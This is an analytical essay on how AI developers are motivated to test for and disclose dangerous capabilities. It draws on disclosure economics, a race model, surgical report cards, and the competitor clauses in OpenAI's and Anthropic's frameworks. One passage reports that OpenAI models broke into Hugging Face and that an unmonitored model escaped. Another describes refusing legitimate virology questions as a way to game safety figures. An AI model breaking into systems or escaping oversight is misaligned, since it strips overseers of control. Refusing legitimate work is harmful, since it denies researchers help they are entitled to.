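- **With a duty to disclose:** An untested developer can truthfully say that it has no results, and buyers pay it 0.5. A developer that tests has to publish whatever it finds, so it also gets 0.5 on average, minus the cost of the test. Nobody tests.
- **With freedom to stay silent:** A developer can test, publish a good result and hide a bad one. If buyers pay silent developers 0.5, it gets 0.5 half the time and an average of 0.75 the other half, or 0.625 overall. The gain of 0.125 more than covers the test, so every developer tests. Buyers then become suspicious of silence, and the results come out.

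*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) describes the same tension. If companies' knowledge of their products' risks is taken as fixed, mandatory disclosure is better for consumers. But companies learn more about those risks when they may keep what they find private, so voluntary disclosure could be better for society overall. The two rules are equivalent under strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes even if it was not at fault. This equivalence is less reassuring for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

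In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, one of the same economists concluded that sellers spend too much on information when they are free to stay silent, and that requiring them to disclose it is better (Shavell, 1994). In the example above, every developer spent 0.1 on a test and prices still averaged 0.5, so if the tests only sorted good models from bad ones, the developers as a group lost money. The tests are worth more if developers also use the results to fix their models. Tests for dangerous abilities show a developer which safeguards it needs, so the harm from a rule that discouraged them could far exceed the money saved on testing.

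Developers have a stronger incentive to avoid testing under AI safety frameworks than in these models, because a bad result can require them to delay a product as well as publish the result. Suppose crossing its cyber threshold would require Larkfield, the invented company, to do two months of work on safeguards. With good tools, its AI model has a 79% chance of crossing, so testing adds an expected 1.6 months of work, approximately. With the weaker tools, the chance is 30% and testing adds an expected 0.6 months, while not testing adds none.

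A duty to report can avoid discouraging tests if it applies whether or not the developer has tested. California's SB 53 requires a model report at release, whatever the developer has found. But its confidential summaries on internal use cover only assessments the developer has made, which is the kind of duty Matthews and Postlewaite warned about. The EU's Code of Practice requires the assessment as well as the report. This stops a developer from skipping the test, though a regulator still has to judge whether the developer put enough effort into it.

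Developers usually choose the test as well. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers who can decide what information to produce about an asset, and finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. It also finds that raising the standard for a pass could give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests. A statement that a model is "below High" is close to a pass/fail result, since a reader cannot tell how far below the threshold the model is.

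A regulator may not always benefit from seeing every test a developer runs. Herresthal, an economist at the University of Bonn, compared hidden and observable testing when the person deciding on a product has a higher safety standard than the person testing it. Both can do better with hidden testing, where the tester chooses what to disclose, if they disagree strongly enough, but if they disagree only a little, hidden testing can help the tester at the decision maker's expense. A public register of AI safety tests could therefore discourage the developers who most fear a regulator's reaction from testing, unless the tests were compulsory.

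### A developer that reported an inconvenient result

OpenAI's conduct over Astra in 2026 is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the unreleased model might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI could have stopped investigating then, but it ran more evaluations. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

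The disclosure came with delays and higher computing needs for OpenAI. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. The company also required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need.

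OpenAI had unusual reasons to be careful, however. Its models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, and officials were asking questions. A Critical rating can hurt sales, but a reputation for exceptional hacking ability can also attract customers who defend computer systems. The break-in better illustrates the danger of not knowing what a model can do. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

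### A model of a race

The economists' models are about buyers, but in a race, rivals read the reports too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how knowing one another's abilities would affect competing developers.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

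A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for itself given what the others do.

Armstrong and colleagues then compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against this, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has added ε of risk for nothing. The two effects balance when:

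s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

In the second situation, each team knows only its own capability. The stronger it is, the more safety it can afford.

In the third case, every team knows every capability, and the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected utility of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, its expected utility is s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worth it if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3, and the chance of a disaster is 70%.

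Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability counts for a lot (µ = 2), high enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability counts for little (µ = 0.5), lower enmity (e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, the surprising result the paper is known for. But AI developers test their own models, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. The effect of publishing everyone's capabilities depends on the race. It raises the risk by about eight percentage points in the first row and lowers it by eleven in the second.

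The model also depends on strong assumptions. There is a single prize, every unit of safety slows a team down by the same amount, and each team chooses once and cannot react later. There is no regulator, and customers do not care about safety. Real developers release AI systems every few months and can respond to one another, and some safety work makes a product more useful. The model is best read as a reason to doubt that more information always helps, since its percentages are not estimates of any real risk.

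Rivals probably learn little about a released model's capability from its safety report that they could not learn by using the product. But a report on an internal model can show them that they are further behind, or less far ahead, than they thought.

### Publishing capabilities and publishing safeguards

The race model covers knowledge of capabilities, but not what would happen if teams could prove to one another how careful they were being. A small extension of the model suggests that such proof could help.

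When two teams have e = 0.5 and one leads by 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and can expect 0.4, while the second team can expect 0.2. If both agreed to complete safety, the leader could expect 1 and the second team 0.5. But the second team could then secretly lower its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and expect almost 0.8. The leader knows this, so it won't keep to the agreement unless it can check the second team's safety level. If it could see the second team's safeguards in time to respond, the second team would no longer gain by cheating.

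Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust and agreements could let teams escape a dangerous race, and warn that secrecy about capabilities can make that trust harder to build.

Information about a model's capabilities is hard to separate from information about its safeguards. A test with safeguards off measures capability, but readers need that result as well as the one with safeguards on to know how much the safeguards achieved. Details of a filter can also help someone get around it. A developer could publish how often its safeguards stopped attacks, and give an outside reviewer the method and the score with safeguards off.

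Even information about safeguards can have mixed effects. When OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring took about 20% more computing power, competitors learned both that such monitoring was feasible and how much computing power they could save by doing without it.

### Heart surgery report cards

Medicine provides better evidence than theory does about what happens when competitors have to publish comparable results. In December 1990, New York's Department of Health began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added death rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing similar reports in November 1992.

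Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors know things about their patients that databases don't record. Suppose a hospital operates on 80 patients with a 2% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk, and the database doesn't record the difference between the two groups. The expected death rate is 3.6%. If the hospital replaces ten of the sicker patients with healthier ones, its expected rate falls to 2.8%, although its surgeons are no better. If those ten patients have a 20% risk of death without surgery, on average one more of them will die, and that death will not appear in the hospital's figures.

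*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this effect in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states over the same years. It also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals have little control over which heart attack patients they get, because these are emergencies, whereas surgeons can turn down a candidate for a planned bypass.

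After the report cards were introduced, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to bypass patients elsewhere, by about 4% to 5% on two measures of how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such change. The share of them who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for all of the increase.

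The sicker patients did worse. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by roughly half a point. The evidence on deaths was weaker. One version of the analysis found a significant increase of 0.8 points, and the other found no significant increase. Hospital spending rose by around 4%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

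They also found that sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which suggests that the report cards, or the attention they attracted, helped match difficult cases with hospitals better able to treat them.

Other research on New York was much more favourable. Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) found large improvements in the quality of care. Some poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients, and highly rated surgeons and hospitals gained business. Dranove and colleagues objected that these studies covered only people who had surgery and left out anyone the surgeons turned away. That is a serious weakness, but the improvements may still have been real, because surgeons may have become both better at operating and more selective. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates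 for bypass surgery.

*Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a Healthcare Economist blog post on this research, concludes that only public report cards improve quality and affect which patients surgeons accept. If that is right, a confidential report to a regulator would reduce the temptation to game the numbers, but also some of the pressure to improve.

AI developers can improve their published safety results by turning away difficult uses, much as surgeons can improve theirs by turning away sick patients. If a developer has to publish how often its model helps with dangerous biology, the easiest way to improve the figure is to make the model refuse most questions about viruses, including those from vaccine researchers. A report that also gave the share of legitimate requests the model refused would expose this. New York's reports had no equivalent figure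 for the patients whom surgeons declined to treat.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have written the race into their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it has to meet three conditions:

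- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- the company publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards stay more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support that claim

The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it does set a floor, but the least careful developer determines how low that floor is. If three companies with this clause stop 90%, 80% and 40% of attacks, the first two could drop to just above 40%, but they could not go lower unless the third company did.

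Whether a drop in safety standards adds much risk depends on the kind of danger. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use the model with the weakest safeguards, so if one company already offers that help freely, a second may add little risk. But each model that might act against its developer's wishes is a separate source of danger. If two such models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%, so a competitor's carelessness doesn't justify adding the second.

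The framework also lets competitors influence a decision less visibly. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the existing risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of those models' safeguards. The framework attaches its three conditions to lowering the requirements, not to this judgement. A competitor's missing safety report could affect the judgement in either direction, since outsiders may suspect that the safeguards are weak but cannot confirm it.

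OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal duties in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model while the remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. A decision to relax safeguards because of a competitor would also have to meet that commitment.

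Anthropic's policy mostly does the opposite and tightens the company's commitments in certain situations. The first two situations below concern "highly capable" models, which are those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
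| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better, and that Anthropic could adopt it for a similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

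A close race with one secretive competitor would trigger neither of the first two. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors with such models, and each independently has an 80% chance of publishing a convincing safety case. The chance that all five do is 33% (0.8^5). Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it does not commit to doing so.

If Anthropic believes the risk from the whole industry is high, it can still go ahead on the grounds that its own models add relatively little. It then has to describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

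These clauses are based on a collective action argument. The total risk depends on what every developer does, so a developer that stops alone bears all the disadvantages of stopping while the others continue. Anthropic also argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because a careful developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

That last step holds only if the good the developer does by staying in the race outweighs the danger it adds by competing. The race model gives some reason to doubt this. With µ = 2, e = 1 and all capabilities known, the chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five, so in the model a team makes the race safer by dropping out. But every team in the model has the same motives, while Anthropic's argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the competitors who would replace it. A company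 in the race is a poor judge of whether its own participation makes the race safer, and outsiders would need good evidence about each company's safeguards to judge this themselves.

Under these clauses, publishing capabilities affects competitors differently from publishing safeguards. If a competitor announces that it will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic may no longer have the lead that obliges it to wait. If the same competitor publishes convincing evidence of strong safeguards, Anthropic comes closer to having to match them, and OpenAI has less reason to relax its own.

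Both companies say they cannot solve this problem by themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives and help them monitor one another. Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough. It also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence, so that a developer cannot gain an advantage by moving to the country that requires the least evidence.
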